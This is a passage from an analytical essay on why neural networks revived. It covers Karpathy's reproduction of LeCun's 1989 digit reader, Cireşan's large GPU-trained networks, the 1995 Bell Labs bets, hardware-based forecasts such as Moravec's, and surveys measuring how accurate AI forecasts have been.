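| Shifted copies of the images | 60 | 2.19% | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 1.59% | 32 |

The 1989 network was trained to output +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the others. Karpathy's new error measure, cross-entropy, treats the outputs as probabilities and penalises the network for giving the correct digit a low probability. After this change, the network got every training image right but did slightly worse on the test images, because it was memorising its examples. The new adjustment rule, AdamW, sets a separate step size for each weight and keeps the weights small.

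Moving the images by up to one pixel in any direction helped most, since it gave the network many versions of each digit to train on. Dropout switches off a random selection of units during training, here a quarter of those feeding one layer, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Karpathy introduced rectified linear units at the same time, but found that they made no substantial difference on their own. This fits the theory, because vanishing gradients are only a small problem in a network of four layers.

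The modern methods together removed about 60% of the errors. Karpathy also trained the network with the 1989 methods on 50,000 images instead of 7,291. The error fell to 2.74%, or 54 misclassified images. With both the extra images and the modern methods, it fell to 1.25%, or 24 images.

These gains overlap. The extra data prevented 28 errors with the 1989 methods but only eight with the modern ones. One reason is that shifting the images serves the same purpose as collecting more of them. Shifting could be counted as either an idea or data, and it also required more computing time, because Karpathy had to raise the number of passes from 23 to 60.

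The larger data set required even more computing. Karpathy ran 100 passes over 50,000 images, or five million presentations, compared with about 168,000 in the original training. On LeCun's workstation, this would have taken about three months. So even if LeCun had had the extra images in 1989, he would have needed a much faster computer or months of training to benefit from them fully.

After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He tried a small version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but it did worse than LeCun's network. He noted that many other later inventions become useful only in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

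Karpathy's error rates may be too low. He used digits from the later MNIST collection, shrunk to the same size, because he believed that the original images were lost. The originals may have survived. LeCun (1989) described 9,298 digits from zip codes on mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. A data set that Stanford distributes, with thanks to LeCun, has the same total and the same split into 7,291 training and 2,007 test images. According to its notes, the test images are notoriously difficult and an error rate of 2.5% is excellent, so Karpathy's 1.59% might have been higher on the original digits. He also used the same test images to judge each change and to measure the final error, which makes the final figures look slightly better than they should.

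A larger reservation is that Karpathy knew which methods to try, thanks to 33 years of other people's research. The 60% measures how much those ideas would have helped LeCun, but not how hard they would have been to find in 1989.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Karpathy kept the network small and changed the methods. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) did nearly the reverse, using ordinary backpropagation to train a network that was very large for its time. The network was of the simplest kind, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

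Most experts at the time thought that this would not work. Hinton's 2006 method of training a network layer by layer, known as pretraining, had offered a way around the vanishing gradient, because backpropagation then only had to refine weights that were already useful. The method used restricted Boltzmann machines, which Kalvapalle (2024), reporting on Hinton's Nobel lecture, describes as pivotal to training deep networks.

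Cireşan and colleagues did not use pretraining. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and it misread 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, or 0.35%. The previous record, set with pretraining, was 0.39%. A difference of four images could easily be chance, but the result showed that plain backpropagation could match pretraining. Size seems to have mattered more than depth, since a network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units each, but fewer weights in total, misread 0.44%.

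The formula above shows why the gradient had not vanished. Cireşan and colleagues used an S-shaped unit from LeCun's 1998 work, with a maximum slope of 1.14 instead of 0.25. They drew the starting weights uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05, which gives a standard deviation of 0.029. For layers of 500 to 2,000 units, the typical factor per layer is then between about 0.7 and 1.5 when the units are near the middle of their range, so the gradient could reach the first layer nearly intact. A well-informed researcher in the late 1990s could have done all of this.

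The 1990s lacked fast enough computers. Training the network took 114.5 hours on a graphics card, and would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor, which ran the network about 40 times more slowly. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors in the late 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so training would have taken ten years or more then. They suggested that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected future progress to come from combining the two.

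Their own experiment was such a combination. Before every pass the program rotated, stretched and bent all 60,000 training images, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. The most effective of these distortions came from 2003 work by Simard and colleagues. A much smaller re-run on a laptop, cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*, gives a rough idea of how much the distortions helped. Its network misread 1.17% of the test digits when trained with them and between 2.0% and 2.2% when trained without them. A researcher in 1995 with Cireşan's graphics card but without these distortions would probably have got a worse result.

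Digits are also an unusually convenient case, because anyone can see how far a 7 can bend and still be a 7. But the same group later trained networks of LeCun's type on graphics cards, again with plain backpropagation, and set records on two collections of object images.

### Hinton's diagnosis and the case for ideas

Hinton thinks that in the 1990s computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small. He also says that researchers usually started their deep networks with weights that were too small, so the gradients died away. He rejects the belief, held by most people at the time, that backpropagation was inherently unable to exploit many layers.

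He also explains why support vector machines succeeded. Statisticians typically work with data that have few dimensions, a lot of noise and a fairly simple structure, and the main danger is mistaking the noise for structure, which support vector machines are good at avoiding. Images and speech have thousands of dimensions and a structure too complicated for any simple model. A network that learns its own features does better on such data, provided it has enough examples and computing power. On this account, it was reasonable for researchers to prefer support vector machines on the small problems of the 1990s.

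Hinton has reason to prefer an explanation in which his method was right all along, but AlexNet's numbers roughly agree with his. Caltech 101, an earlier image collection that Fei-Fei Li built, had 9,000 images, and the ImageNet competition had about 150 times as many. AlexNet had 1,000 times as many weights as LeCun's 1998 network and more than 20 times as many training images as the MNIST digits, so each pass through the data took at least 20,000 times as much arithmetic. A founder of Thinking Machines, which built parallel computers in the 1980s, gave a similar estimate. He told Web of Stories that people did run neural networks on the company's machines, but that the machines were still "thousands of times too slow".

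The images would have been almost as hard to get as the computers. According to Understanding AI, Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that choosing and labelling millions of pictures with the help of undergraduates would take more than 18 years. They finished in about two because they had two tools that didn't exist in the early 1990s: image search engines, which supplied candidate pictures, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks.

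Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, also thinks computing power was the main thing missing. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) quotes his memory of a talk that Hinton gave at Berkeley in about 1981. The talk inspired Norvig and his fellow students to write their own neural network, which learned exclusive-or. They then ran it on a real problem for two days without success and went back to programs based on hand-written rules. Norvig thinks a modern computer would probably have solved the problem in five seconds. He describes the later changes to the algorithms, including dropout and a new activation function, as small.

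But Norvig cannot know that his program would have succeeded with more time. A network with badly chosen starting weights can train for years and learn almost nothing in its first layers, so he could not easily tell from two days without progress whether the computer was too slow or the method was wrong.

The case for ideas also has firmer support than anyone's recollections. On Hochreiter's memory test, extra computing power would have been nearly useless without LSTM. Karpathy's changes removed most of a network's errors without enlarging it. AlexNet used both rectified linear units and dropout. Even Hinton's list includes an idea, since better starting weights need only a better rule for choosing them.

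Some of the missing knowledge was that a supposed problem with backpropagation was not a real one. Critics had long argued that it would get stuck in a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve although much better ones exist elsewhere. Hinton said in an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024) that people believed this for many years without checking it. They could have checked by measuring how a trained network's error changed in every direction around its final weights, which would have shown whether the network was stuck or had only reached a flat stretch.

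### How far the three can be separated

The evidence shows fairly clearly what was missing for particular tasks. Remembering something across 100 steps required LSTM or another new idea. Reading digits mainly required more computing power, because backpropagation and distorted images were otherwise enough to equal the best methods known in 2010. Recognising a thousand kinds of object in photographs, as AlexNet did, required a large network and over a million labelled images, and nobody could have supplied either at a reasonable price in 1995.

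Nobody can work out from this what percentage of the comeback to credit to ideas, data or computers. In Karpathy's experiment, modern methods alone prevented 50 errors and extra data alone prevented 28, but both together prevented 58, fewer than the sum of 78. How much each appears to contribute therefore depends on which is added first. The figures would also change with the size of the network, since some ideas don't help a small one.

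Computing power still has a special place among the three, because it limited how many ideas researchers could try. The five training runs in Karpathy's table would have taken nearly four weeks on LeCun's workstation, not counting failed attempts. On the laptop they took about 15 minutes. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether deep networks trained by plain backpropagation really failed or "just need more training time", and pointed out that the test could take months on an ordinary computer. Slow computers may therefore be one reason good methods arrived late, and part of the apparent shortage of ideas may have been a shortage of computing. But slow computers can't be the whole reason, because researchers could have checked for local optima on the small networks of the time.

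Minsky had faced the same difficulty in the 1950s, when he hoped that a big enough network might learn to imagine things. In a passage that Liu quotes, he recalled concluding that the plan was either mistaken or needed thousands, perhaps millions, of neurons. He could not afford a machine of that size, so he could not find out which.

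## Could a careful forecaster in the 1990s have seen the comeback?

On 14 March 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik signed two bets at Bell Laboratories, each for a fancy dinner, with Yann LeCun as witness. Jackel bet that by March 2000 people would understand quantitatively, with clear conditions and bounds, why big neural networks trained on large databases worked as well as they did, though Vapnik would still win if he found the explanation himself. Vapnik bet that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Each man lost the bet he had proposed. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of online course slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, reproduces the signed sheet as a "historical document".

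Few people were better placed to judge than Jackel and Vapnik. Jackel headed the department where LeCun built his digit readers. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, remembers the department as stimulating and competitive, and says the support vector machine was invented there in 1991. In 1995, the year of the bets, LeCun, Jackel, Vapnik and eight others published *Learning Algorithms For Classification*, a comparison of methods for reading handwritten digits. Jackel and Vapnik drew opposite conclusions from the same results.

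### What each man got wrong

Vapnik's doubts came from a theory he had helped to create. It measures a method's capacity *h*, the largest number of examples that the method can fit whatever labels they carry. A unit with two inputs and one layer of weights can fit any labelling of three points that do not lie on a line, but exclusive-or defeats it at four, so its *h* is 3. For *n* training examples, and leaving out a small term for the degree of confidence, the theory guarantees that

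test error ≤ training error + √(*h* × (ln(2*n* ÷ *h*) + 1) ÷ *n*).

LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 weights and learned from 60,000 images. If *h* is about equal to the number of weights, which is probably an underestimate, the square root is 1.3. The theory's upper limit on the network's error rate for new images is then 130%, while the actual rate was about 1%. LeCun would have needed 240 million images, or 4,000 for every weight, to reduce the square root to 0.05.

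Jackel expected somebody to find a much tighter bound within five years. Nobody did, and *The paper that killed deep learning theory* credits a 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues with ending the optimism. They gave training images random labels, and standard networks learned every label. A network trained this way can only guess the labels of new images. Any bound based on capacity alone applies equally to this network and to one trained on the correct labels, so it cannot explain why the second one does well on new images.

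As late as 2021, Belkin wrote in *Fit without fear* that theory had lagged far behind practice, though the gap was starting to close. Ideas from Vapnik's side of the argument were helping to close it. Researchers were studying idealised neural networks through their mathematical equivalence to kernel machines, the family that includes support vector machines (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

Vapnik was therefore right that the theory would be hard to find, but wrong to think that users would wait for it. Banks wanted a machine that read cheques, and in the early 2000s several of their high-speed scanners still ran LeCun's networks, according to *Yann LeCun's Home Page*. In a later lecture handout, Vapnik listed neural networks and support vector machines among the methods that could generalise from data with very many dimensions. He still had reservations in 2015, when, according to KDnuggets' *Does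 Deep Learning Come from the Devil?*, he acknowledged neural networks' impressive performance but thought they had the flavour of brute force.

Neither bet mentions faster computers or larger collections of images, which Hinton thinks the networks lacked. The believers at Bell Laboratories also didn't act as if a comeback were near. LeCun did not work on neural networks between 1996 and 2002, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, and spent part of that time on a format for compressing scanned documents.

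### Forecasts from hardware

Those who came closer reasoned mainly from the price of computing. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that matching a human brain would take about 10¹³ operations a second. Ten years later, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he raised this to 10¹⁴ and showed his working:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
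2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴.

Moravec also argued that AI had progressed slowly because its computers had barely become faster. As prices fell, he said, AI researchers had bought more computers instead of faster ones, so from the 1960s until about 1990 they ran their programs on machines capable of roughly a million instructions a second. Since then the power available to each program had risen several hundredfold, and ideas that people had dismissed were starting to work.

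In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of that year he wrote on his blog that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hochreiter's supervisor and co-inventor of LSTM, committed his career to the method that later succeeded. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, writes that his laboratory published many of the basic ideas of the later revolution in 1990 and 1991, when few people were interested. His best-known date, about 2040, rests on a different kind of reasoning. In a 2006 paper, he pointed out that the intervals between the great events of history seemed to be halving and would reach zero around that year. He also wondered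 whether the pattern only reflected how people remember the past.

| Forecast | How it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million before 2010, and for $1,000 by 2030 | Right, and cautious. Virginia Tech built such a supercomputer for about $5 million in 2003, and a $700 graphics card passed the mark in 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ operations a second in cheap machines in the 2020s | About right. A $1,600 graphics card came close in 2022 |
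| Moravec, 1999: general-purpose robots as capable as a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040 | Too early at the start. In 2010 the typical household robot was a vacuum cleaner |
| Legg, 2011: human-level AI with 50% probability by 2028 | Still open |
| Legg, 2011: proto-AGI within eight years | Roughly three years late. DeepMind's Gato combined images, text and control of a robot arm in 2022, without hearing |
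| Schmidhuber, 2006: convergence in about 2040 | Still open, and too vague to score |

Moravec's hardware forecasts are impressive, but the hardware was the easier part. In 2003 nobody could have turned Virginia Tech's machine into an artificial mind. His figure also covers only running a brain, not training it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, a language model from 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, one of Moravec's machines would need more than 6,000 years to do that. He also expected robots to master perception and movement first and human reasoning last, but by 2026 neural networks were proving new theorems while robots lagged well behind.

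Moravec had used the same method before and got a very different result. In the magazine Analog in 1979, he projected that hardware equal to a human brain would be available in ten years for the price of a medium-large computer. If software kept pace, machines that thought as well as people would begin to appear at about the same time. A careful reader in 1998 would have known that his date had moved by several decades in twenty years.

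Legg's forecast is harder to fault. His three dates imply slightly less than even odds of human-level AI by the end of 2026, so its absence by then would be only weak evidence against his forecast. But he may be right about the date even though half of his reasons were wrong, because he expected much of the design to come from neuroscience, and very little of the design of today's language models did.

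### What the sceptics knew

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained in *Logical or Connectionist AI?* that people still presented neural networks as a revolutionary idea. He wrote that they had been "failing" to produce real AI for thirty years, meaning that they had not succeeded yet. He added that this fact did not by itself justify any particular conclusion, and he never claimed that neural networks could not work. But nothing in the essay would have led a reader to expect AlexNet four years later. By 2023 he guessed that AI smarter than humanity might need between zero and two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

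The usual argument for neural networks was that the brain is one. Sceptics replied that the resemblance was superficial. In *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001), the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared the argument to calling a car a better model of animal locomotion than a bicycle because the car touches the ground in four places. This was a fair answer to the biological argument, but not to Moravec's, which uses the brain only to estimate how much computing is necessary.

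There was evidence in favour of neural networks, but well-informed people explained it away. In an interview that Liu reprints, the interviewer recalls a conversation with the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller in about 2003. She told him that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but that they were too ad hoc to be worth attention. Norvig, his guest, agrees that their makers had tuned them to particular digits, and says that researchers would discuss what to change for a single image. Norvig now thinks he should have concluded from the results that the approach was good.

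Even supporters of neural networks were cautious. The chip designer Carver Mead told Wired in 1994, in an interview recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, that neural networks would not take over the world in five years. He advised looking for uses where they had a slight edge over the "entrenched technology".

### Why the proof came so late

The pseudonymous writer gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that these misjudgements were almost unavoidable. When computers are slow and data scarce, researchers can get better results by building in knowledge by hand than by letting a general method learn everything. The general method has more to gain from faster computers, but nobody can afford to demonstrate this yet. Money and students go to rival methods, so its supporters make fewer attempts and its record gets worse. Making it work takes many failed experiments, and nobody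 will pay to run them on a supercomputer when the record is so poor. The neglect lasts until hardware is cheap enough for a few people with almost no funding to run as many experiments as they need. They then produce results that nobody can deny, and progress that might have been gradual looks sudden.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hand-built system makes errors on 20% of cases, and each tenfold increase in computing removes a tenth of its errors. A general method starts with errors on 60% of cases, but each tenfold increase removes three-tenths of them.

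| Computing power | Hand-built system | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 42% |
| 100 | 16% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 12% | 10% |

If computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, the general method overtakes the hand-built system after about 22 years. A funding committee that compares the two at the start will choose the hand-built system, and it will make the same choice in any new comparison over the next two decades.

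But anyone who had the first two rows could have worked out the rest. Gwern, who is usually willing to follow a trend on a graph, cannot remember ever seeing one for neural networks, and asks what graph he should have believed. Something close to it was available at Bell Laboratories. In *Learning Curves*, presented at the NIPS conference in 1993, Corinna Cortes, Jackel, Vapnik and two colleagues trained networks on small sets of examples and fitted a curve to the errors, of the form

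error = *a* + *b* ÷ *n*^*α*,

where *n* is the number of examples. The curve predicted how well a network would do on a much larger set, so the laboratory could drop a poor candidate before spending weeks on it. The two men who would bet against each other in 1995 had thus already helped to devise a way of forecasting the performance of neural networks. They used it to plan the next training run. Extending such a curve to a thousand times more data would have been much riskier, because nobody knew whether it would keep its shape.

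Gwern calls his argument the flip side of *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Sutton claims that seventy years of AI research show that general methods exploiting growing computing power win in the end, by a large margin. He writes that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while and satisfied the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning.

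Even if a forecaster in 1995 could have read Sutton's essay, they would not have known to back neural networks, because support vector machines also learn from examples. They could, however, have calculated how each method's computation grows with the amount of data. A support vector machine with a kernel compares training examples in pairs, so a full table of comparisons has 3.6 billion entries for 60,000 images and about 2 trillion for the 1.4 million images in the ImageNet competition. The computation for one pass through a neural network's training data grows only in proportion to the number of examples. But simpler support vector machines don't need the table, and they won the ImageNet competition in 2010.

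Gwern's further claim, that in no alternative history could neural networks have won decades earlier, is too strong. He concedes that existing supercomputers could have produced impressive demonstrations some years sooner if researchers had known the right techniques. Computing power was not uniformly scarce either. In *Image Processing Research Dept at AT&T Labs Research*, LeCun describes a neural network chip, first tested by his colleagues in 1992, that could do 4 billion multiplications and additions a second. It held only 4,096 weights, with six bits of precision each, so it was better suited to running a small trained network than to training a large one.

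### Approaches that did not come back

Gwern and Sutton both write in hindsight about the approach that won. In 1995 the supporters of almost any struggling method could have said that it needed more computing power, that its rivals were taking all the funding and that proof would come later. To judge this argument, one has to look at the other methods for which people made similar claims.

According to Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), a history of AI written in the 1980s would have emphasised theorem proving, logic programming, expert systems and heuristic search. In 1982 Japan's government made logic programming the basis of its Fifth Generation project, which was to build computers that could reason, converse and translate. The government spent more than 50 billion yen on it over about a decade. The engineers reached the lower end of their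 speed target, at more than 100 million logical inferences a second, but the machines did not gain the expected abilities. Ordinary computers are now far faster than the project's, yet logic programming has still not become the main route to AI. Formal logic did become important in programs that check mathematical proofs, including proofs that neural networks write.

Expert systems gained little from faster computers because their main cost was human labour. People had to interview specialists, write the rules and revise them whenever the product or the law changed. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, tried to overcome this by writing down common sense, in the hope that a large enough store of knowledge would make further learning easy. Lenat estimated in 1986 that he would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and assertions, and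 had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Its builders, like believers in neural networks, had said that the reward would come only at a much larger scale, but it did not come when they reached that scale.

Gwern could fairly answer that his argument predicts that hand-written rules will lose. Genetic programming is a harder case for his argument. John Koza of Stanford started with random computer programs, kept those that did best on a task, and combined and mutated them over many generations. The method is general and needs a great deal of computing, and its supporters can point to evolution just as neural network researchers point to the brain. In a 2003 book, Koza and colleagues reported that results had become more substantial with each of five roughly tenfold increases in computer time. This is close to the graph that Gwern says he never saw for neural networks, but an investor who followed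 it would have backed the wrong method. Evolutionary search is still useful. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses it, but with a language model proposing the changes to the programs.

These are a handful of cases that people happen to remember, and nobody has a full list of neglected approaches from which to calculate a success rate. Bayes' rule still limits how much neglect should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an approach one chance in 20 of eventually dominating AI, then learns that most experts have abandoned it. Suppose also that experts at some point abandon 90% of the approaches that fail and 60% of those that succeed. The forecaster should then multiply the odds of 1 to 19 by 60 ÷ 90, which lowers the chance from 5% to 3.4%, so the experts' verdict is only weak evidence against the approach.

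If Gwern is right that researchers almost always abandon the winners for a while too, the 60% rises to 90% and the chance stays at 5%. It would rise above 5% only if experts abandoned future winners more often than future failures. Nothing in the history suggests that they do, so pointing out that people once laughed at neural networks too doesn't strengthen the case for another abandoned method.

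There was better evidence than that for neural networks in 1995. They were among the best methods for reading digits, banks were paying for them, and Jackel's own group could measure how they improved with more examples. A careful forecaster could have concluded that a comeback was quite likely if computers became thousands of times faster and somebody collected the data. But that evidence gave no reason to expect the comeback in 2012 rather than in 2002 or 2030.

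## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Jackel, Vapnik and Moravec are just a few forecasters whom people happen to remember. Measuring accuracy fairly takes many forecasts, all collected before anyone knew the outcome. Collections like this exist for events a year or two away, such as test scores. Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to check because it has not arrived, so we can so far identify only the ones that were too early. We know that someone who predicted in 1970 that it would come in 1990 was wrong, but we can't yet tell whether a prediction of 2150 is off by a century.

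### Dated predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI*. They reported that the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from the time it was made. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and earlier ones that had already failed. If these findings are right, AI researchers know no more about the date than anyone else.

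But the comparison between experts and non-experts came from a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, led by Katja Grace. The spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at a date, but not whether they were an expert. One of the eight methods listed was "expert authority", which seems to have meant expert intuition without further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala apparently counted the 62 predictions with this label as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Moravec, Schmidhuber and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

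Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by who had made each prediction:

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. But the groups seem to differ, and the people trying to build general intelligence expected it soonest. That could be because they know the most about it, or because people who think a goal is distant rarely make it their career.

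How predictions get into a collection may matter more than how anyone sorts them afterwards. Muehlhauser warned that about 70% of one well-known collection came from three groups of people. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two likely biases towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. An early 1970s survey by Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, supports the second point. He questioned about ten times as many people as had made the well-known public predictions before 1980. Most respondents seem to have correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's data set counts the whole survey as one prediction.

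Early public predictions of human-level AI, most famously Minsky's, were too optimistic, but they are weak evidence of what most researchers believed at the time.

### Estimating how far AI has come

In August 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance to human abilities. He chose this question over asking when human-level AI would arrive because researchers know the past of their own subfield better than the future of AI as a whole. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson put his own answer at 5 to 10% for the areas he knew best, those related to probability, and said he had noticed no acceleration. Others with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* also lists later answers, such as 5% from Melanie Mitchell for reasoning by analogy.

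At a constant pace, an answer of 10% implies that reaching human-level AI takes 200 years in total, and an answer of 5% implies 400. In either case, twenty of those years have already passed.

The result is very sensitive to this percentage, and nobody can measure it without knowing the total distance to human-level AI. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that the estimate of that distance grows as AI advances. Before a program could pass the bar exam, passing it might have seemed close to human-level intelligence. Afterwards, people noticed how much of a lawyer's work the exam leaves out. Researchers could double their achievements and still estimate that they had covered 5% of the distance, because their estimate of the total had doubled too.

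The assumption of a constant pace matters even more. Suppose the pace doubles every decade, and the field covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in the last two decades. The first decade contributed 1.7% and the second 3.3%. The next four would contribute 6.7%, 13.3%, 26.7% and 53.3%, so the field would reach human-level AI in about 39 more years, instead of the 380 it would take at a constant pace.

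Hanson's method also treats the subfields as if each had to reach human level separately, but one insight can advance many of them at once and make the extrapolations for all of them unreliable. Two months after his post, Krizhevsky presented AlexNet, and within a few years neural networks had replaced specialised methods in vision, speech recognition and translation. An estimate based on twenty years of progress in hand-designed image features would have reflected the pace of a method that researchers were about to drop.

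The estimates depend heavily on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the calculation to several groups. The answers from Hanson's respondents imply 372 years. The answers from everyone who answered the same kind of question in a 2016 survey imply 36 years, but those from people with at least twenty years in their subfield imply 142. These veterans may know better how hard the problems are, or they may work in older subfields that advance more slowly. The median from the 2023 survey was 19 years.

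### Surveys of AI researchers

The 2016 and 2023 surveys belong to a series that AI Impacts runs. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the series received 352 responses in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and almost all the questions stayed the same. This makes the series the best record of how researchers' expectations change.

AI researchers' forecasts changed a great deal between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Such a large shift in about one year shows that the occupation forecast was never very firm. In 2023, the 50% dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart, but the 10% dates were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037, so the two forecasts disagree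 mostly about the distant future.

The distant dates partly depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts fit a curve through these points before combining the curves from all respondents. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance within 50 years and no estimate for any later date. The analyst's choice of curve then determines when the chance reaches 50%. This happens after 97 years if the curve assumes the same chance of success in every remaining year, or after 83 years if it is a straight line.

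Since human-level AI has not arrived, one can only check the researchers' forecasts of smaller milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the dates they had forecast for various achievements with what happened. Six came later than expected and six came earlier, which is what should happen if the researchers gave each achievement a 50% chance of arriving by its forecast date. Most errors were small. For example, the researchers had expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019, and it reached that level that year.

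A later survey round was much less accurate about mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a survey from December 2024, in which the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. He had thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and new insights. Many mathematicians would have found that reasonable. An even split of early and late errors, like the one in Asterisk's check, therefore doesn't mean the next error will be small.

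### A year of forecasts, marked

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 replied. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Measure | When people were asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
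| Cybench: professional security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks. They underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because some thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for breaking into computers. Many forecast revenue by extrapolating growth of two or three times a year. Their starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times.

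A good part of the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecasts came from learning about a jump in scores that had already happened. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered before the announcement. Forecasts made after it were much higher.

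The 421 forecasters were also not a cross-section of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Cotra, whose biological anchors model had given a median of 2052, came third. Epoch AI points out that someone can predict rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to come late, because they think benchmarks leave out most of what makes people useful. We therefore can't tell whose timeline is right from a year of good benchmark forecasts.

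The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. A common way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened:

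(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) ÷ 3 = 0.26.

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Three questions are too few to prove anything, but the result suggests that the skill shown on benchmarks did not carry over.

To test people for overconfidence, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked them questions about AI's near future and had them give ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answers. Far more than 10% of the answers fell outside those ranges.

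### Superforecasters and experts

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament estimated when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The experts did better, but they too had thought it unlikely. An event with a probability of 8.6% should happen about one time in twelve, so this single result does not prove that either group was badly calibrated.

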